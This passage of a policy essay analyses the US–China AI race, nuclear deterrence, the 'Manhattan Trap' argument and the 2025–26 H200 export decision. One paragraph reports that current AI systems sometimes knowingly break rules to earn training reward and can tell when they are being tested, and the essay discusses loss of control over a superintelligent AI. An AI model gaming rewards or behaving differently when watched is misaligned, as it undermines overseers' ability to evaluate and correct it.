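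Other strategists would rather make AI harder to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient AI industry, inspired by measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike early, but on its own it would also protect a country that was trying to build a monopoly.

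### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A country has much less reason to attack its rival's data centres if it expects its own nuclear weapons to keep it safe. Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there are three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or stop the missiles in flight.

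Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works through seawater, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But an attacker would need an enormous number of sensors, some in waters its enemy controls, and the enemy could jam them or send out decoys.

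Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack. He grants that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. He also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

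Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. The attacker would have to find these trucks, the submarines and any bombers in the air at the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). To get a 90% chance, it needs about 99.9% against each one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a breakthrough in sensors might expose many submarines at once, or a clever decoy might save many. This makes a breakthrough more dangerous than the calculation suggests, but it also makes it harder for the attacker to know its real odds.

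James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues reported, gives the full argument in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He thinks the attacker's uncertainty is a major obstacle, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. An AI might calculate a high chance of success, but its owner would have no good way to check the calculation. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply trust an AI's conclusion that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

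Fearon argues that attacks on command systems would probably disable an arsenal only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender can also keep these systems off outside networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons themselves rely on old, simple technology and aren't connected to a network that anyone could hack directly. They are less sure about the systems that transmit launch orders.

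Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. Missiles can change course or travel with decoys, and a country can look for other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, however, argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Fearon complains that no sensible discussion of policy is possible if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine, and compare people who speculate about superintelligent weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

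The specialists are persuasive about improved versions of existing methods, but their judgement is less reliable if AI produces a century of inventions in a decade. The hawks' best reply is that AI could give a country a brief opportunity to act before a rival can respond. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Even then, the attacker would have to build and deploy its new weapons, which Fearon thinks would take factories and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Nearly all of those weapons would also have to work, because the defender needs only a few of its own to survive.

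If deterrence does hold, the winner of the AI race will still face limits. Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is far too risky to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more. If the United States tried to stop China from developing stronger technology, China might care enough to outbid it.

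The winner could still gain a lot. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them there would not have been credible. A country with far better AI could win such conventional wars. They think that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere, for example in the South China Sea. That would give Washington a strong reason to want a lead, though winning would bring much less than world domination.

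An attempt to undermine deterrence could be dangerous even if it failed. A government that feared a disarming strike might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically. The Soviet Union had a partly automated one, known as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

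In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US try to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions behind such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman examine what would follow if both assumptions were true, without claiming that either is.

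They argue that China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. They consider three reasons China might not attack and find a problem with each. China might not realise what was happening, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. The United States might try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself, but that would require the two countries to be nearly level, which would leave the United States no time to spend on safety.

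This last point is the strongest part of the paper. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a large lead so that the leader can slow down, since a small lead leaves no time for caution. But a large lead also gives China more reason to attack. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China will keep up if it can steal the research and will have more reason to use force if it can't. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, adds that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas and agreements that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. With AI, the situation could change within weeks or months.

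The first of these three escapes is less clearly ruled out. Katzke and Futerman assume the United States would race only in self-defence. Someone who wants to secure American dominance, as Amodei does when he hopes for an "eternal 1991", could see an unsuspecting China as an opportunity. Even a purely defensive government might want to finish before China realised what was at stake.

If the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance that it would fail to do so, but they argue that the first assumption makes failure both more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To gain such an advantage before other countries caught up, the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it.

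Even an obedient AI could endanger American democracy. The few people in charge of it, in a company or the government, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, and could use it to seize power. Secrecy and haste would make it harder for Congress or the courts to stop them. Hawks can answer that the United States only might become a dictatorship, while China already is one. That is a good reason to prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, but not to prefer it to an agreement under which nobody builds one.

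Whether such an agreement is possible depends on what each side expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
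| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect.

The result is very sensitive to the numbers. In the table, being left behind is only slightly worse than a race between both countries. But Katzke and Futerman say that a government concerned with survival would count being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst outcomes. If the value of being left behind is changed from 0 to −20, the United States needs to be at least 72% confident that China will hold back. If winning alone is worth more than 10, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Hawks who expect a good outcome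 from an American victory are in effect giving it this higher value.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary commercial AI. But the leading companies develop their most powerful models as commercial products, so inspectors would have to examine the companies' commercial work. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to enforce it, whereas Katzke and Futerman think a shared fear of war might be enough to enforce one.

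The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues covers some of the same ground but relies less on the two assumptions. Its three main risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. It treats a seizure of power at home as a further objection. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that China would start a preventive war, because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think the danger of such a war would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, and that a race could also turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

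There is also newer evidence that control is difficult. Current AI systems sometimes knowingly break their rules to earn a reward in training, and can often tell when someone is testing them. This makes it risky to rely on hurried safety tests, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape control. Competition adds to the pressure to hurry. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

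Hawks reply that a lead at least gives the United States time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that a government also has to want to use that time, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. They put more hope in sharing safety research with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

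One can accept these arguments and still support some chip controls. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older policy of staying ahead in technology, which they say need not involve such a race. Some critics of the race would even use chip controls to prevent it. Abecassis suggests that countries draw their red lines at advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computers, which are easier to monitor than research. Brundage would let countries buy the newest chips if they met safety standards and accepted inspections, and cut them off if they cheated. This is very different from denying chips to China in order to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that limits based on hardware are unlikely to last, since better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary equipment.

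### Whether China is racing

All these arguments change if China isn't trying to build superintelligence first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. His claim is about a race to superintelligence for world domination, and he does not deny that China wants to be good at AI.

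China's public policy mostly fits his view. The 2017 plan sets out a broad industrial ambition, and the later AI+ programme aims to get AI into use. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The patience of DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also suggests that China is not racing to build it.

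Some evidence supports the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Abecassis thinks China clearly intends to match or surpass the United States in science and technology in general, and a country with that aim might well join a race once it thought the prize was real. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese security analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, but they offer no evidence that China's leaders agree with those analysts.

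A very large Chinese project would be difficult to hide, so the failure to find one is evidence that none exists. The reason for its absence is unclear. China might not want such a project, or it might not yet be able to supply one because export controls have made the necessary chips scarce. Hawks can claim the second explanation as a success for the controls. Public statements don't settle the matter, since a country that planned to follow closely and overtake later would have no reason to announce it.

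Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge about who promotes the story is easier to support. Zuckerberg invoked China to argue against regulation in 2018, and in August 2026 he was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues allow that some of these people sincerely believe there is a race, and people who stand to gain from a claim can still be right about it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States has not consistently acted as though it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

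The hawks' main reply is that China's intentions could change faster than the United States could respond. If a lead takes years to build and China could decide to race within months, the United States might act too late if it waits for proof that China is racing. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some advantage in chips, but a weaker one for announcing a race to superintelligence, because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, China may start racing if Americans convince it that a race is under way.

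## December 2025 to 2026: The case that the applied gap will stay small, and the decision to sell H200 chips

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government collecting a 25% fee. The Biden administration had banned sales of chips this powerful. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump's stated reason was that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Whether allowing the sales was a serious mistake depends largely on how much difference better AI makes in practice. Someone who expects it to give one country a decisive lead would consider advanced chips about the worst thing the United States could sell, while someone who expects the applied gap to stay small may think the revenue outweighs the risk.

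### The decision and its conditions

The administration had already reversed its three-month-old ban on the weaker H20 in July 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China after US export nod*, reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had called the chip controls a "failure" that helped Huawei grow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks where the United States wanted rare-earth minerals. That suggests the government was using the controls to bargain for other things, whatever it believed about the future of AI.

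The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

Tarun Chhabra, by then Anthropic's head of national security, had warned against selling the H200 a few days earlier. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He thought loosening the controls could come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Jake Sullivan, quoted by Brookings, called Trump's decision "nuts". The opposition was bipartisan. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in January the Republican-led House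 Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill requiring licences for certain chip exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence. They would now decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that both the H200 and AMD's MI325X meet. Among other things, the exporter has to show that

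- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them,
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received,
- the buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use, and
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement also made the 25% payment possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government taxes these chips as imports, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced semiconductor articles* explains that this import triggers a 25% tariff, which the administration wrote so narrowly that it covers little besides these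 two chips. Some commentators still consider the arrangement an illegal fee for a licence.

These conditions protected American buyers better than they limited China. The volume cap grows with American purchases and applies to each product separately, so Nvidia's sales don't use up AMD's allowance. Oddly, a Chinese company that wanted H200s in Beijing could get a case-by-case review, but if it wanted them for its own data centre in Malaysia, officials would still start from a presumption of denial.

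### Licensed chips and delivered chips

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have links to the Chinese military. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30% of the approvals.

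Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Each licensed chip has at least roughly the TPP of an H100, so if all of them had arrived, they would have increased China's computing power by more than 40%.

Most of the chips did not arrive. Brookings found that none had shipped by late February. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

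Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, or about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* notes that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before over revelations including a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence.

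| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Commerce Department approved, same period | 879,868 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Reported limit on Beijing's import approvals, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Rough number implied by Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October | 60,000 to 100,000 |

The last row assumes a price of $25,000 to $40,000 a chip. It is only a rough guide, because the $2.4 billion also includes other Hopper products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* At the same prices, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion, so most of them can't have been part of those sales.

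Once Washington had issued licences, Beijing became the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says Chinese officials were reluctant to depend more on American technology. They let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had already complained in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. If the purpose was to take customers from Huawei, Beijing could prevent that by blocking their purchases, as it did for most of the year.

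The episode is therefore little evidence of how much large sales would have helped Chinese AI, but it does show that Chinese companies wanted more computing power than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that remained legal. The Chinese government was willing to make its best AI companies wait, which suggests it did not think a few months could decide who dominates the world.

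### Who expects a small gap

The applied gap could stay small even if China doesn't build the best models, as long as an American lead loses most of its value by the time the models are used in factories, hospitals and armies. This could happen in several ways, some more convincing than others.

The scholars who make this case have little money at stake. Jeffrey Ding studies how technologies spread. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. The essay also announces a non-profit to study these bottlenecks, and Kapoor and Narayanan are writing a book on the subject, so they do have their reputations at stake.

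Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. At $25,000 each, the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would bring in $85 billion. Nvidia also makes a different argument, which the Trump administration largely adopted, that the United States benefits when Chinese developers build on American chips because otherwise Huawei gets the business. Kessler's official reason for the new policy, in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, was that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Someone could accept this and still expect AI to give enormous power to the country that leads in it, but then selling the chips would be reckless.

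### Copying a model and running it

The simplest reason to expect a small gap is that followers can copy. Besides using published research and distillation, a Chinese laboratory can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the laboratory then releases its own weights, as DeepSeek does, every Chinese company can use them. In its February 2026 article, Brookings writes that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, relies entirely on Chinese chips and has coding abilities similar to those of Anthropic's tools.

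Hawks answer that China stays close behind partly because the United States lets it. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two Republican committee chairmen blame smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology, and want to stop all three. Better enforcement might well widen the gap, but Chinese engineers could still read American papers and download American open-weight models, and China has plenty of good researchers of its own.

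A copied model also needs chips to run on. Lennart Heim had made this point in 2025, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, used it to argue against selling the H20 to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports Moolenaar's argument that even the H20 was well ahead of Huawei's chips in the fast memory that inference needs. He wanted officials to allow exports only of chips that were at most slightly better than the best China could produce in quantity, a test the H200 would easily have failed.

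How much this limits China depends on how many chips it can make, and estimates differ widely. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that the United States' suppliers probably made about a hundred times as many, which together imply a 400-fold difference in the computing power produced. The analysis that Anthropic cited in 2026 has Huawei producing 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, a 25-fold difference. The comparisons' different years and companies are unlikely to explain so large a discrepancy. Even if the difference is only 25-fold, China would be far behind in the number of AI workers it could run on its own chips.

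The price of H200 servers supports the hawks. If copying models were enough, Chinese companies would have no reason to pay triple for hardware. Anyone arguing that the gap will stay small therefore has to show both that China can copy American models quickly and that extra computing power gives the United States little advantage.

### When a good-enough model is enough

Many jobs have a level of performance beyond which a better model adds little. Once a model can reliably read invoices or spot faulty welds, a smarter one isn't much more useful for that job. The leading country can automate such a job first, and the follower can do it some months later. After that, cost and effort matter more than whose model is best. As models improve, more jobs reach this point in both countries.

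This argument fails where the job is to beat an opponent. A model that looks for software flaws is good enough only if it finds ones the other side's model hasn't already found and fixed. Success at jamming radar, hiding submarines or planning a campaign also depends on how good the enemy's AI is. A country could match its rival in 95% of uses and still lose a war because it was behind in the rest.

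Hawks say that such abilities can reach the field within weeks. Chhabra cited a case from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations with largely autonomous hacking. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. Claude Code had first become available that February, so the group turned a new commercial product into a spying operation within seven months, without having to retrain an army or rebuild a factory.

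The example is good evidence that cyber operators adopt AI quickly. It is much weaker evidence for chip controls, because the hackers used an American company's model running on American computers. It also shows a follower exploiting a new ability without having built it. Chhabra's answer to such attacks was better AI for defence. Separately, Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using Claude because Chinese firms were reaching American models through foreign subsidiaries.

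Computing power also matters more in a contest. If two countries have equally good models for finding software flaws, the one with ten times as many chips can search ten times as much code. But extra chips add little to a task like reading invoices once there are enough to read them all.

### How fast organisations change

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the fullest statement of diffusion theory. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many ordinary industries, and not, as is commonly thought, by dominating the most advanced new one. Spreading a technology this way depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread new ways of making machinery more widely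 and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, which then put computers to wider use and stayed ahead.

In Ding's cases one country ended up well ahead, so his theory doesn't predict a small gap. But the lead took decades to build, and the country with the most impressive inventions did not always win. Hawks can accept much of this. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, cites Ding with approval and says the United States beat the Soviet Union partly because it was better at putting inventions to use.

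Slow adoption does, however, make a short lead less valuable. Suppose two countries adopt a technology at the same speed, along the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, but one starts *L* months after the other. If each takes *T* months to go from 10% to 90% of potential users, the largest difference between them at any moment is

largest difference = tanh(1.1 × L / T)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to the number itself when that number is small. If the follower is eight months behind and adoption takes 20 years, the leader is never more than about 4 percentage points ahead. If adoption takes two years, the difference reaches about 35 points. The follower is eight months behind in both cases, but only in the second would anyone notice much.

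Much therefore depends on whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. Kapoor and colleagues expect the technology to keep improving quickly but think institutions will hold back its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs then go into clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that use lags invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Armed forces work in many such fields, though a country that is losing a war may accept risks that a hospital wouldn't.

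Surveys from early 2026 supported them. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll, 38% of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as three months earlier. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". But these figures don't compare countries, so they can't show whether AI is spreading more slowly or more quickly in China.

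Programming should be the easiest test for those who expect rapid change, because the work is already digital, programmers like new tools, and a computer can check many of the results. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise.

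The second study shows that managers can get more out of AI if they insist on it, at least when they count code changes. The first suggests that much of the extra code never turns into a product. A simple model shows what this could mean for the applied gap. Suppose writing code is one stage of producing a release, and AI speeds up only that stage:

output = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here *s* is the share of the original time that went into writing code, and *k* is how much faster AI makes it. A rise of 180% means *k* is 2.8. For output to rise by 30%, *s* has to be about 36%. If a better model made coding ten times faster than without AI, output would be 48% above the original level. A country whose tools made coding more than three times as fast as its rival's would therefore release only about 14% more software.

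The model leaves a lot out. The 180% figure is the top of a range, and a release can be anything from a small fix to a new product. But it shows how a large gap between AI models can shrink to a small one in results when people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

Those who expect faster change can reasonably reply that AI won't be confined to one stage. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do some of the work of adopting AI, such as connecting it to old software, testing the results and writing instructions for staff. Electric motors could not help redesign factories in this way. If AI in the example above also halved the time for everything other than coding, output would be about 2.8 times the original level, rather than 1.5 times. Chhabra expects AI to transform many areas of science and manufacturing in "years,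 not decades".

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that agents are ready for this. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. In their tests, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Changing an organisation is also open-ended work, and part of it depends on laws and on who takes the blame when something goes wrong. The hawks' reply is therefore strongest for software companies and cyber units. It is weaker for most of the economy, though that could change quickly if agents get better at open-ended tasks.

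### Factories, electricity and AI+

If the main obstacles are physical, China may be better at overcoming them. Chhabra, who wants tighter controls, gave the Senate a long list of Chinese strengths. China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and it can build over 200 times as many ships. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% for American regional grids. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which don't run all the time, but China is still much less likely than the United States to run short of power for its data centres. That helps it use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work.

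Chinese policy aims to put AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council published the AI+ plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are for AI agents, devices and other applications to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't say precisely how to measure this. Ding found that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which is a reason to doubt that China will meet the targets. But China has met ambitious industrial goals before. Sullivan notes that it makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and he lists robotics among the industries it now wants to control.

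Sullivan thinks the United States has misunderstood the contest by assuming that breakthroughs would more or less automatically turn into economic and military power. China, he argues, has worked on making that happen, with state banks and regulators pursuing the same goal. It also has no real barrier between civilian and military technology, so advances made in its factories can reach its armed forces. In his account, the United States could keep its lead in models for years and still fall behind in using them.

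Chhabra and Sullivan conclude that China's other strengths are a reason to control chips. If China already has the factories, engineers and electricity, advanced chips are the main thing it lacks, and each one is more useful there than in a country without the rest. Chhabra warned that China might be "far better positioned" than the United States to use powerful AI for manufacturing and military mobilisation. Amodei had the same worry in 2025.

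This argument is reasonable, and it makes Chinese industry weak support for the view that the gap will stay small. If AI needs factories to have its full effect, equal access to AI could produce a large gap in China's favour. The argument also weakens the claim that chips alone would give the United States a decisive advantage. A country that can't build enough ships or interceptors won't get them just by having a better model, at least until AI has helped it build new factories. Chhabra acknowledges this when he says the United States could win the sprint to better models and still "lose the marathon" if it is slow to adopt them.

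### The argument from a plateau

Brookings defended the H200 decision in February 2026 with a different argument from Ding's or Kapoor's. It granted that strict controls might have made sense if superintelligence were close and required American chips. But it argued that AI progress had stalled, that the leading models were becoming interchangeable, and that future gains would come from useful applications. Strict controls would then shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for very little benefit.

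The premise soon proved wrong. By April, Anthropic had its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, and AI kept improving rapidly through the rest of the year. Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, wrote in November that they expected the rapid improvement to continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case never depended on AI progress levelling off. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned that anyone who moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. If hospitals and armies take years to change, they will do so even if a better model comes out every few months. Faster progress widens the distance between what AI can do and what most organisations do with it.

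The claim that models are interchangeable is weaker. A Chinese model that is several months old may be good enough for routine jobs. But in a contest such as hacking, the newest model is worth more when progress is fast, because a lead of a few months makes a bigger difference. Followers also have to keep copying newer models, each of which may take more computing power to train and run.

Brookings loses its main reason for thinking the sales were safe. Someone who expects slow adoption and continued progress has to allow for the possibility that AI will eventually speed up adoption or AI research itself. The commercial argument also looks weaker than it did in February. Brookings knew that China had attached conditions to imports but still expected American companies to lose the market mainly because of American rules. By November, Beijing was keeping out hundreds of thousands of licensed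 chips.

### A policy for several futures

Brookings took its framing from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman in the January 2026 issue of Foreign Affairs, reprinted by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sullivan and Feldman think most arguments about AI policy depend on unstated assumptions about the future. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the lead or planning to imitate. The two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

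In the four worlds where superintelligence is achievable, they recommend different priorities:

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them, and consider a new Manhattan Project | Protect the lead, take more time over safety, and reassure other countries |
| Breakthroughs are easy to copy | Keep up at the frontier, but concentrate on defences against AI that will spread anyway | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, and compete in robotics and exports |

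If AI capabilities level off, they say, a crash programme to reach the frontier makes less sense and getting AI into use matters more. They still see a use for long-term investment in research and manufacturing, because a race between two countries with limited AI could go on for a very long time.

The framework is useful because it separates questions that people often treat as one. A hawk who thinks superintelligence is near may still be wrong about export controls if China can easily copy the results. Sullivan and Feldman also point out that policy affects the answers. For example, selling H200s makes it easier for China to catch up, and an American breakthrough could make China suddenly start racing.

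It is less helpful to an official who has to decide on a licence today without knowing which world this is. Sullivan and Feldman advise planning for the most likely future while checking how the policy would work in more dangerous ones. That tends to favour caution about exports, since the United States can loosen controls later but can't take back a chip it has sold. The Biden Treasury's old objection, that controls push China to build its own chip industry, favours looser controls.

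Sullivan's support for controls depends less on superintelligence than the framework suggests. In *The Tech High Ground* he writes that the contest with China has no finish line, yet he still calls advanced computing one of the most decisive advantages the United States has. Even in the superintelligence worlds, he and Feldman say, chip controls become essentially useless only if China has a good alternative to American computing. If copying is easy for some other reason, such as theft or distillation, they think controls can still give the United States more time. In 2026 China had a partial alternative at best. Its officials thought Chinese processors were good enough to run many models, but they still let companies import some H200s for training.

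## April to December 2026: The goal of a 12-to-24-month lead, and how large the gap is

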